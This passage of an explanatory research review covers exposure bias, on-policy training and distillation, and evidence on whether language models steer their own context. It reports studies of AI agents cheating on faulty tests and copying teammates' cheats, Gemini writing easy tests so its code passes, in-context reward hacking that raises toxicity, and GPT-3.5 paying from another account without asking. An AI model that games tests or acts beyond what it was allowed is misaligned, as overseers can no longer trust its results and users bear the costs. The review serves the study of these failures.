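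Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of everyone's latest programs. In that file, the software labelled any program that passed the tests as accepted. Once an accepted cheat appeared there, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those figures alone don't show that one agent's cheating influences the next, because agents are probably tempted to cheat on the same problems. Vaid also planted cheats in the file. One accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 44% to 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

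An accepted cheat shows an agent that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Permission matters by itself. When agents working alone read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty file and no such sentence. The method seems to matter too. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the file still cheated.

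Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far one cheat could spread. Each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. On a second problem, nobody cheated in 3,055 submissions, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheaters on the first problem to 12%. In smaller teams, warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated.

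In one experiment, Vaid kept a text the same and changed only its stated author, which most studies of self-written text don't do. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the same accepted cheat presented either as a teammate's work or as its own earlier attempt. It cheated 84 out of 84 times when the cheat was presented as a teammate's and 72 out of 84 times when it was presented as its own. The self-correction blind spot, in which a model is less critical of its own text, would suggest the opposite result. But copying a forbidden shortcut differs from overlooking a mistake, and both rates are too high to infer much about models that are less inclined to cheat.

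The habit also carried over to a new problem. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat started a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The notes passed on little of the habit, perhaps because they left out the cheat or the label that had approved it.

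## Whether training on self-written text removes the problem

If a model goes wrong because it learned from good text and then had to continue from its own, the natural remedy is to train it on its own text. The training then needs a way to determine what the model should have written next, because no human author ever continued from its mistakes. The main methods use an expert, the original text, a score for the finished output, or a second model.

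### An expert corrects the learner

DAgger, a method Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, works in rounds. An expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording. The learner then performs the task while the software records every state it reaches. The expert labels each state with the right action, and the learner trains again on all the examples collected so far.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, plain imitation didn't improve with more laps from a human driver, but after 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Mario Bros., the imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's learner also got stuck at first, but it learned to get free because the expert labeled those moments.

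The guarantee uses the quantity $u$ from the earlier bounds, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then takes over. Let $\epsilon_N$ be the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on all the states from $N$ rounds. If $N$ grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, one of the learner's policies has an extra cost of at most

$$uT\epsilon_N + \text{a constant}.$$

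For 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand and a $u$ of 5, the first term is 5, whereas the bound for plain imitation is 1,000. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because $\epsilon_N$ may be higher than the error rate on the expert's own states, since the learner now has to drive well on the grass as well as on the road.

In the test closest to language, a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at each letter as a clue to the next. Its accuracy was 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. DAgger needed no new labels in this task, because the third letter of "cat" is T whatever the program guessed for the second. In ordinary writing, the right next word depends on the words before it, so an expert would have to read every draft. Ranzato and colleagues say that finding the best next word after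 an arbitrary sequence of words is generally intractable.

### Mixing the model's words into the prefix

*Scheduled sampling*, a method from Bengio and colleagues, needs no expert. Before each prediction during training, it randomly either keeps the true previous token in the prefix or replaces it with one the model has just produced. It almost always keeps the true token early in training and favors the model's token later. The target is always the next token of the original text.

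The method contributed to a winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition. In tests, it raised the BLEU score from 28.8 to 30.6, while a model that trained only on its own tokens from the start scored 11.2. Replacing tokens with random words from the dictionary raised the score to 29.2. On CIDEr, another overlap measure, random words gave more than half of the method's improvement. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from making training harder, as Schmidt argued, and not from showing the model its own mistakes.

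Keeping the original target is a serious flaw. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the training text is "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is still the fifth word of the original, "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk".

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this flaw remains even with unlimited data. Take texts of two words, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with true distribution $P$. When the model's own first word replaces the true one, the target $x_2$ comes from a text whose first word the model never saw. The replacement carries no information about the target, so the best prediction is the overall frequency of each second word. If $\lambda$ is the probability of keeping the true first word, and the model has learned the frequencies of first words correctly, the best prediction under this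 training is

$$Q(x_2\mid x_1)=\lambda\,P(x_2\mid x_1)+(1-\lambda)\,P(x_2).$$

Suppose half of the texts are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". With $\lambda$ at one half, the trained model follows "New" with "York" only 75% of the time, so a quarter of its texts are "New Angeles" or "Los York". As $\lambda$ approaches zero, that share rises to half. In the limit, the model learns which words are common at each position, and it recovers from its mistakes only because its predictions no longer depend on what it has written. Huszár suspected that the captioning model did well because its training stopped before it reached that limit.

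### Scoring the whole output

Ranzato and colleagues instead let the model write the rest of the sentence and scored the result, using the policy gradient from the discussion of steering. With about 10,000 words to choose from at each step, a randomly initialised model almost never wrote anything worth rewarding, and training didn't converge. Their method, MIXER, therefore starts with teacher forcing. It then has the model write the last two or three words of each sentence for the reward, then a few more, until it writes the whole sentence. Their version of scheduled sampling appears in the middle column.

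| Task and score | Teacher forcing | Model's words mixed in | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

Reducing exposure bias can't explain all of these gains, because MIXER also trained directly on the test score. Its headline model trained on ROUGE had a BLEU score of 5.8, lower than the 8.2 of the model trained by teacher forcing. If the training had only made the model better at continuing its own text, both its ROUGE and BLEU scores should have improved.

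Reasoning models learn from the same kind of signal, usually a check of the final answer. A single score shows that a 10,000-token solution is wrong, but not where it went wrong.

### A teacher that grades every token

Huszár proposed a different goal, which penalises a model for writing text that is improbable under the true distribution. This goal, the *reverse* KL divergence, averages over the model's text instead of human text. It was hard to compute because a collection of human texts doesn't give the probability of an arbitrary new one, but a stronger language model can supply a substitute for that probability.

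That is the idea of *on-policy distillation*. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. A stronger model, the teacher, reads the same answer and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. With $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

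If the student gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the penalty is ln 8, or about 2.1. If they agree, it is zero. (Despite the name, the teacher has nothing to do with teacher forcing.)

*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the method as a descendant of DAgger. The company scores each token only by its own penalty, ignoring the penalties on later tokens. Training therefore doesn't reward a token for steering the later text, as a reward for the whole text would.

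The experiment began with Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 60% on the 2024 AIME after fine-tuning on solutions to 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. By extrapolation, reaching 70% through more imitation would have taken about 2 million prompts and nine times as much computation, or 30 times as much if the teacher also had to write the solutions. Thinking Machines also quotes these results from the developers of Qwen3:

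| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | unreported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

These costs exclude training the teacher, which has to be done first. Even so, the method has spread quickly. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained this way with more than ten specialised teachers.

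The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on the student's own text, because on-policy distillation also gives far more detailed feedback than a single reward. Imitating a teacher's text is a better comparison, since it also provides a target for every token. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on Qwen3-8B-Base with roughly equal computation. Imitation did better on one set of maths problems (91.3% against 87.4%), and the two were within three points on two harder sets. On-policy distillation did much better (66.5% against 55.4%) on MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge and reasoning outside the training domain.

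If the main benefit were to stop errors building up, long maths solutions should have gained the most. Instead, the student seems to have kept or generalised its other abilities better. The two methods used different teachers, though, so the comparison isn't exact.

Exposure bias can also shrink without training on text the student wrote. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) measures exposure bias as the student's distance from the teacher on prefixes the student wrote, minus its distance on prefixes the teacher wrote. A student trained to match all of the teacher's next-token probabilities can still choose a wrong token where only one is right, such as a plus sign in a derivation. Training on one token sampled from the teacher at each position concentrates the student's probability on fewer tokens, but it also reduces variety where several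 words would work. A student trained with a mixture of the two methods matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's own prefixes than one trained only to match all the probabilities, yet it had less exposure bias and better test scores. Across seven pairs of models, methods based on this mixture beat the on-policy methods they were compared with, using about a tenth of the training compute.

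### When the teacher reads a flawed beginning

An example from Thinking Machines shows a weakness of this kind of grading. The right answer to a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan is zero, because they melt, but the student treated it as ordinary arithmetic. The teacher, which could solve the problem, penalised the words that began the wrong approach but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it.

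The early penalties may have been enough in this case. But the teacher was predicting how flawed text would continue, which its own training had rarely prepared it to do. On-policy training uses prefixes that are familiar to the student but unfamiliar to the teacher, a problem Wang, Yan and colleagues call *reversed exposure bias* in *Backtracking When It Strays* (May 2026).

Part of their evidence is weak. The teacher consistently gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did, but on average this must happen whenever one model scores text that a different model wrote. Their other measurement is more informative. As the text got longer, the teacher's predictions after the student's text moved further from its predictions after text it had written itself.

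Accuracy is a more direct measure. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had teachers finish solutions that weaker students had begun, then trained the teachers by reinforcement learning to reach the right answer from those partial solutions. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of maths competition problems.

| Share of the student's solution kept | Qwen3-4B | After training on beginnings | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | After training on beginnings |
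|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 54.4% | 46.6% | 49.1% |
| Half | 28.9% | 49.9% | 37.1% | 43.4% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 43.8% |

Qwen3-4B was less than half as accurate when it continued from half of its student's solution as when it worked alone. The student solved only 12.5% of the problems alone, so most of its partial solutions probably weren't leading to correct answers. The experiment didn't have the teachers continue from half of their own solutions, so it can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effects of its length and errors.

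The second column shows that a model can learn to recover from bad text. After training, Qwen3-4B scored only 4.5 points lower when continuing from half a solution than when starting from scratch, although training lowered its accuracy from scratch by 6.6 points. The students gained less than the teachers. In three pairings, the students' averages were 3.8, 3.0 and 0.8 points higher with adapted teachers than with ordinary on-policy distillation. Two of these pairings included a control, in which the teacher received the same amount of extra training on complete problems, and this helped the student less.

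Another response is to rely less on the teacher late in an answer. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that grading only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as grading all of it, while grading only the last 30% taught the student very little. The paper attributes this to the teacher, whose chance of reaching the right answer dropped quickly towards the student's as the student-written beginning got longer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern and suggest it arises because students are weaker at the planning that happens early on, which could also be true.

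In *Backtracking When It Strays*, when the teacher assigns too low a probability to one of the student's steps, the software returns to the step where the probability dropped most sharply, and the teacher continues from there. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds the teacher's correction after it, so the student trains on an example of recovering from its own error. This improved results by about 3% on average.

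Training on the student's own attempts takes more resources for agents, because each new attempt also needs live tools. In *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (July 2026), Liao, Dong and colleagues save the teacher's runs, including the tool results. The student then chooses only the next action at selected points in those runs, and the teacher grades that action. Early steps get more weight than late ones. Training needs no tool calls and is at least four times as fast per run. The students did as well as those trained with full on-policy distillation on search tasks, and better on maths when the teacher was much stronger.

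That result fits poorly with the compounding view, because the replayed histories come from the teacher. The student practises single decisions but never has to continue from its own earlier mistakes. It still does well, which suggests that good grading mattered at least as much on these tasks as practice on self-written histories.

### Learned self-correction

Grading each token teaches a student model to avoid mistakes, but correcting a mistake already in the context is a different skill. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models for it directly in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Before this training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of maths problems at its first attempt. When it was told that its solution might contain an error and tried again, its accuracy fell to 41.4%, because it changed 4.6% of its answers from wrong to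 right and 15.8% from right to wrong.

Training the model on pairs of wrong and corrected answers barely helped, and its second attempts scored only 1.8 points higher than its first. To find out why, Kumar and colleagues tracked the correction rate during this kind of training. The rate kept rising on a fixed set of the original model's mistakes but fell substantially on the new mistakes the model made as it trained. The model had learned to correct errors it no longer made, which is a clear example of exposure bias.

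SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts. Rewarding correct answers isn't enough, because a model can get full reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it. SCoRe therefore first trains the second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the original model would write. It then trains both, with a bonus for improvement between them. Before training, accuracy fell 11.2 points from the first attempt to the second, and after training it rose 4.4 points. The test still included an instruction to look for an error, so it didn't measure whether the model would notice one unprompted.

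### Recovery from a wrong start

Reasoning models have since learned to recheck their work without such a prompt. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They took correct solutions to maths competition problems, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and placed the rest at the start of the model's reasoning. In a second version, they also changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. This change cut accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B.

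These drops overstate the harm, because the unaltered version gives the model nearly the whole solution. Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark of problems with a faulty first step, on which eight open reasoning models lost at most 11.4%.

Models of the same size differ widely in how well they recover. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) interrupted correct reasoning with a distracting passage. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 60.6% of the time on average, compared with 82.4% for DeepScaleR, which other developers made from that model by reinforcement learning. This suggests that on-policy training helps, but OpenThinker3, another model of that size, reached 95.2% after learning to imitate a larger model's reasoning. All of these models did worst when the distraction came at the very beginning.

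*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) examined a model's own mistakes rather than distracting passages, using Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at the 2026 AIME. The researchers cut each attempt at ten points and had the model continue 16 times from each. In the attempts they show, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. These failures therefore seem to have had a point after which the model could rarely recover by itself. Because the researchers selected attempts that failed, the result doesn't show how often the model passes such a point and recovers.

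Ordinary on-policy training gives a model less practice recovering from mistakes as the model improves. If a model gets one answer in a thousand wrong, 10,000 training answers contain only about ten failures. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) therefore starts reinforcement learning partway through wrong answers. One version picks the starting point so that the model succeeds about half the time. The paper reports better recovery from early mistakes, in line with the teachers that learned to finish their students' bad solutions.

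### Situations that training never reached

On-policy training covers the states that the model reaches during training, but a deployed model can reach others, for example by writing longer answers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on only the first 256 tokens of its answers. Its score on one set of maths problems rose from 20.1% to 50.0%, but its score on MMLU-Pro fell from 9.1% to 1.5%. Training on full answers raised the MMLU-Pro score to 41.3%. They suggest that the small model became better at starting answers but worse at continuing them. The 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro score more than doubled even with 256-token training, so larger models may carry what they learn well beyond the trained length.

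The "full" answers in that experiment had at most 16,384 tokens. A Vending-Bench run can be more than a thousand times as long, and no published experiment discussed here trains a model on its own text at that scale. Training can also leave out the tool results and user behaviour that the model will encounter in use. A student model trained on a teacher's recorded searches gets no examples of what its own bad searches would have returned. A model trained in short conversations with cooperative simulated users gets no examples of its own replies on the twentieth day with someone in growing distress. Douglas and colleagues' proof that retraining leads to the best policy assumes that the model keeps training on the task it will face.

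Researchers could measure this gap directly by training copies of one model on-policy with different length limits, then checking whether each copy's error rate starts to rise soon after its text passes its own training limit.

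## Whether trained models steer their own context

The gradient calculation showed that training by reward can teach a model to choose an opening for its effect on what follows, but not whether current models have learned to do this. The evidence ranges from repeated phrases to deliberately easy tests, and it bears on four claims of increasing strength.

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Predictability | The model writes text that it can predict well |
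| Usefulness | Its earlier text helps it to write its later text |
| Dependence on reward | It writes the earlier text because of the effect on later reward |
| Generalisation | It does this in situations unlike its training |

A model is steering only if it meets the standard of dependence on reward. The word "because" in that row could mean that training strengthened a habit because it led to reward, or that the model works out the effect of its text as it writes. Changing the consequences would help distinguish the two, since a model that works out the effect should adapt, while a habit continues.

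The same text could also appear because training made the model's outputs less varied, because the model is imitating people who plan ahead, or because the software around it keeps whichever outputs score well.

### The same phrases in a hundred answers

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base models with versions trained on human preferences, mostly from the Llama 2 family. They took 80 short prompts, such as a question about the main differences between Python and JavaScript, and collected 100 continuations of each from every model. They then aligned the continuations with a program biologists use for genetic sequences.

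Across the tuned models' answers to the same prompt, but not the base models', long passages recurred word for word and in the same order, with freer text in between. Li and colleagues call these passages *anchor spans* if they have at least 30 characters and appear at the same place in at least 20% of the continuations. For an average prompt, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of the tuned model's answers, and about a quarter of the answers shared a 25-word sequence.

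The tuned model's answers overlapped with each other far more than the base model's did, even when Li and colleagues controlled for its reduced variety. They used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together have a probability of $p$. Setting $p$ to 0.9 for the tuned model and 0.7 for the base model made their short word sequences about equally varied overall. The tuned model's variety was therefore distributed differently, with most of it between the fixed passages.

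The tuned models were also unusually confident about their own text, giving their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. The base models stayed well below 0.7 on both their own text and human text. The tuned models were less confident on human text and predicted it worse than the base models did, even when it came from chat data like that used in their training. When the researchers adjusted the tuned 70-billion-parameter model's sampling to make its output roughly as varied as its base model's, the tuned model was still more confident.

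In a last test, the researchers checked whether the models' hidden states contained information about later tokens. They trained a linear readout on the hidden states of the 7-billion-parameter models, at layer 28 of 32, to predict tokens one to three places beyond the next one. The readout predicted the tuned model's own text more accurately than the base model's own text.

These results are good evidence of predictability, at least in those models, but weaker evidence of usefulness, because nobody removed the anchor spans to see whether the rest of the answer got worse. The readout result is similarly limited, because predictable text is easier to predict from anything, including hidden states, and Li and colleagues explain their result this way. Comparing the readout with one given only the preceding words would show whether the hidden states contained any further information.

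### Why reward might favour predictable text

Li and colleagues argue that an agent must be able to predict its own later actions in order to plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one opening always leads to an answer worth 0.8, while another is equally likely to lead to an answer worth 1 or 0.4, an average of 0.7. A model that can't control how it will continue should take the first opening, even though only the second can lead to the best answer. Because a base model's continuations vary widely, training that starts from one would favour familiar phrases that rarely go wrong.

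The same calculation suggests that the preference should fade. Once the model has learned to continue the second opening well, that opening is worth 1. A model that still avoids it is making the same mistake as Douglas and colleagues' card player, who opened with a heart on the assumption that a random player would make the later moves. So anchor spans could be a sensible precaution or a leftover from early training. Li and colleagues expect something like anchor spans in any agent trained from a next-token predictor, but they tested only a few models from 2023 and 2024.

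### Predictability without reward

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) tested newer models, including Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen. They measured the *branching factor*, which converts the average entropy per token into an effective number of choices. Tuned models had a branching factor two to five times lower than base models, and at the start of an answer the gap could be as large as 12 for a base model and 1.2 for a tuned one.

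In most cases, the branching factor also fell as a text got longer, including in base models. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens of the same length. In both base and tuned models, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. A model's own text can therefore narrow its later predictions even if training did not reward this.

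This seems to contradict Cao and colleagues' finding that base models' entropy is too high on their own text. The sampling method may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, which removes many of the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues think start derailments.

Some developers publish intermediate versions of their models, so Yang and colleagues could also measure when the narrowing happened. In one pipeline, on a story-writing task, teacher forcing on example responses lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Reinforcement learning then lowered it only to 2.17, as did a simpler form of preference training, so teacher forcing accounted for about 90% of the total drop. Teacher forcing also had the larger effect in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 (a 42.3% drop, against 20.5% from preference training),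 but preference training had the larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter version (25.6% against 14.9%).

Imitation can thus produce much of the predictability that Li and colleagues found. If the example responses all open and close in the same few ways, a model that copies them will too. In another experiment, a small tuned model supplied single words wherever a large base model was unsure. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. The base model could already produce the predictable continuations once it was given a few conventional words.

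Yang and colleagues also report that accuracy fell sharply when a reasoning model stopped at its 25th or 200th token and sampled a new continuation. They conclude that the model had committed to a path. But a new continuation drawn from the same probabilities should be right as often, on average, as the original. The drop must come from a difference in how the researchers sampled or scored the two, so it isn't good evidence of commitment.

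### Planning a rhyme

Rhymed verse is a better test of usefulness, because the rhyme comes at a known place and the words before it can make it easier or harder to reach. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" (internal patterns of activity that stand for those concepts) were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as its end. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

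The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model is proprietary. Several groups have since looked for such features in open models.

In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged each model's internal activity at the end of lines that rhymed with one sound, did the same for another sound, and added the difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. This usually changed the rhyme and also the words before it. For example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

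To test whether the earlier words in the second line helped set up the rhyme, they deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. If the model had ignored the rhyme while writing the line, it should now produce the right sound only by chance. Every model did better than chance, and larger and instruction-tuned models generally did better than small and base ones.

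That supports usefulness, but the average difference between two sets of lines may reflect their subjects as well as their sounds. Lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and a second line on the same subject will tend to end in "light" even if the model has no plan. Matching the first lines for subject would remove this doubt.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if an internal representation causes it both to write a particular later word and to write a context that suits that word. They studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first write "an". Only the 14-billion-parameter model usually got this right. Switching off its features for the coming word made "an" less likely, and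 strengthening the same kind of features helped smaller models that had failed.

For couplets, the result was mostly negative. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line moved the largest models to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they had chosen a sound in advance. But they had not prepared for it, since the lines they wrote after the change led to the new rhyme no better than their original lines did.

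The two papers study some of the same models, so their results probably disagree because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word, and that strong a push could hide a small contribution from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues removed the rhyme, which makes their test more sensitive to a slight bias in the wording. Both results would fit if the models prepare for the rhyme only weakly.

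Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a word's feature there made that word open the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. Replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. In Maar and colleagues' tests, changing the last word of the first line worked in every model, but changing the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. These results suggest that small models may keep the rhyme at the last word of the first line and retrieve it from there when needed.

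*Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates places in the model where a readout can recover the coming rhyme from places where replacing the activity changes the rhyme. Only the second kind of evidence shows that the model uses the information.

None of this shows that planning depends on training by reward. A model that only imitated poets would also write lines that prepare their rhymes, and base models with no training by reward wrote such lines too. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning might add pressure to plan, because a model that wrongly writes "a" then has to continue from it. This pressure could explain why instruction-tuned models score higher, but so could imitation of well-planned examples. Testing the same model on the same couplets before and after reinforcement learning would help to decide between these explanations.

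### Checking, backtracking and keeping notes

Pai and Xian's experiment with deleted reasoning showed that a reasoning model's earlier text can help it later. There is also some evidence that what the model writes depends on reward. DeepSeek-R1 was trained on its final answers, so a sentence such as "let me check that" could become more likely only through its association with correct answers later.

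We can't infer this history from the finished behaviour, though. OpenThinker3, which recovered well from distracting passages, had learned by imitation. A model can copy the habit of checking from text whose author learned it because checking was rewarded. A model's reasoning can also justify an answer it already favours. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models then wrote explanations that led to it.

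The link to later reward is more direct in systems that train a model to manage its own memory. MemAgent, from 2025, reads a long document in pieces. After each piece, the model rewrites a short memory, and the software discards both the piece and the old memory. The model then answers a question from the final memory alone. Training rewards a correct answer and credits every rewrite that led to it. MEM1, also from 2025, similarly trains agents to keep a running summary in place of their earlier turns.

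A note in such a system is useful only through what the model later does with it. If training improves the notes, it must do so through later reward, at least by strengthening note-writing habits that led to it. But higher accuracy alone could also mean that the model has become better at using notes of the same quality. Swapping notes between the trained and untrained models would separate these two effects. If the untrained model answers better from the trained model's notes than from its own, the notes have improved.

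MemAgent also provides a little evidence of generalisation to longer texts. Its developers trained it on texts of about 32,000 tokens and reported only a small loss of accuracy on the same task with texts of up to 3.5 million tokens.

### Easy tests for one's own code

The clearest evidence of dependence on reward comes from an experiment that changed only the credit a step received for later reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on programming problems with two steps. Gemini first wrote ten tests, and another language model scored them for validity and correctness. Gemini then wrote the program with its tests in the context, and was rewarded for the share of them that the program passed.

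This gives the model an incentive to write tests that are correct but too easy. If a program is supposed to decide whether a number is even, the model could test it on only 2, 4, 6 and 8. A program that always answers "yes" would pass every test.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the rewards from both steps. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point for correctness, and the program then earns 0.95 with easy tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. The total is 1.95 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so training favours the easy ones. The alternative method, MONA, credits each step only with its own reward. Both kinds of test then earn 1 point at the first step, so training favours neither.

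The results matched this calculation. Across ten training runs with each method, ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write easier tests, including sets in which every test had the same correct output. Its programs scored well on those tests but badly on a separate set of good ones. With MONA, the model's programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate ones. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both versions of the model had tried the easy-test strategy during training, but only the version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives credit for later reward, adopted it.

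The later reward caused the early text, and the rival explanations have trouble accounting for the difference between the two versions. Both started from the same model, with the same examples to imitate, the same software and the same scores at each step. If training by reward only reduced variety, there would be no particular reason for it to favour easy tests in one version and not in the other.

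The experiment doesn't show whether the model foresees its own program while it writes the tests. A habit of writing simple tests, strengthened over many problems, would give the same result. The researchers also set up the task to show the effect. They told the model it was a "bad programmer" so it would have room to improve, and they suspect that this changed how it explored. They evaluated it on the kind of problem it had trained on, so the result doesn't show whether the effect generalises.

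### Feedback loops without training

Early text can also raise a later score when the model's parameters stay fixed. Pan, Jones and colleagues named this effect *in-context reward hacking* in their 2024 paper, *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. It occurs when a model's outputs feed back into its context and, over a run, both the score it pursues and some harmful side effect go up.

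*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Alexander Pan, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote Twitter posts about news stories. Each round, it had to write a more engaging post than the last one. GPT-3.5 judged which of the two was more engaging, and the winner went into the next prompt. Over 11 rounds and 100 topics, both engagement and toxicity rose, although average toxicity stayed at about 0.1 or below on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for non-toxic posts reduced the effect but did not remove it. Among three Claude 3 models, the effect was stronger in the larger ones.

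Selection by the software could produce this pattern even if the model had no foresight and contributed only random variations. Suppose each new post's engagement differs from the last one's by a random amount with a standard deviation of one unit, and the software keeps whichever post gets more engagement. The average gain is then 0.4 units per round, or 4 units after ten rounds. If changes in toxicity have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.5 with changes in engagement, toxicity rises by 2 units over those ten rounds.

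GPT-4 did more than that, since the prompt asked for more engagement each time. In a related experiment with 80 kinds of writing task, the software always kept the latest version, and scores still tended to rise. Selection therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the model may simply have followed an instruction to increase some quality of the text. Nothing in either experiment suggests that the model wrote one post to influence the next.

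A second set of experiments used tool errors in place of a judge. In one task, GPT-3.5 had to send $332 to John and got an error because the account held too little money. It tried to add $1,000, which also failed, then found another linked account and paid from that one without asking. Across the tasks, the models violated reasonable limits more severely as errors accumulated. This may be partly because a model that tries safe methods first has only less safe ones left once those fail. Each action also had an immediate purpose, so the model didn't need to plan for its later context.

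### An author and a judge with the same history

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan et al., 2024) studied a loop in which one model plays both author and judge. The loop started from 23 college application essays written by people. Five times, the judge scored the essay and suggested changes, and the author revised it. Human readers scored every version separately, and three of them read each essay without its history.

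With GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, the judge's scores rose while the human scores stalled and then fell. The gap between the two scores was statistically significant when author and judge had the same number of earlier versions in context, but not when one had a single earlier version and the other had three. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose for later essays.

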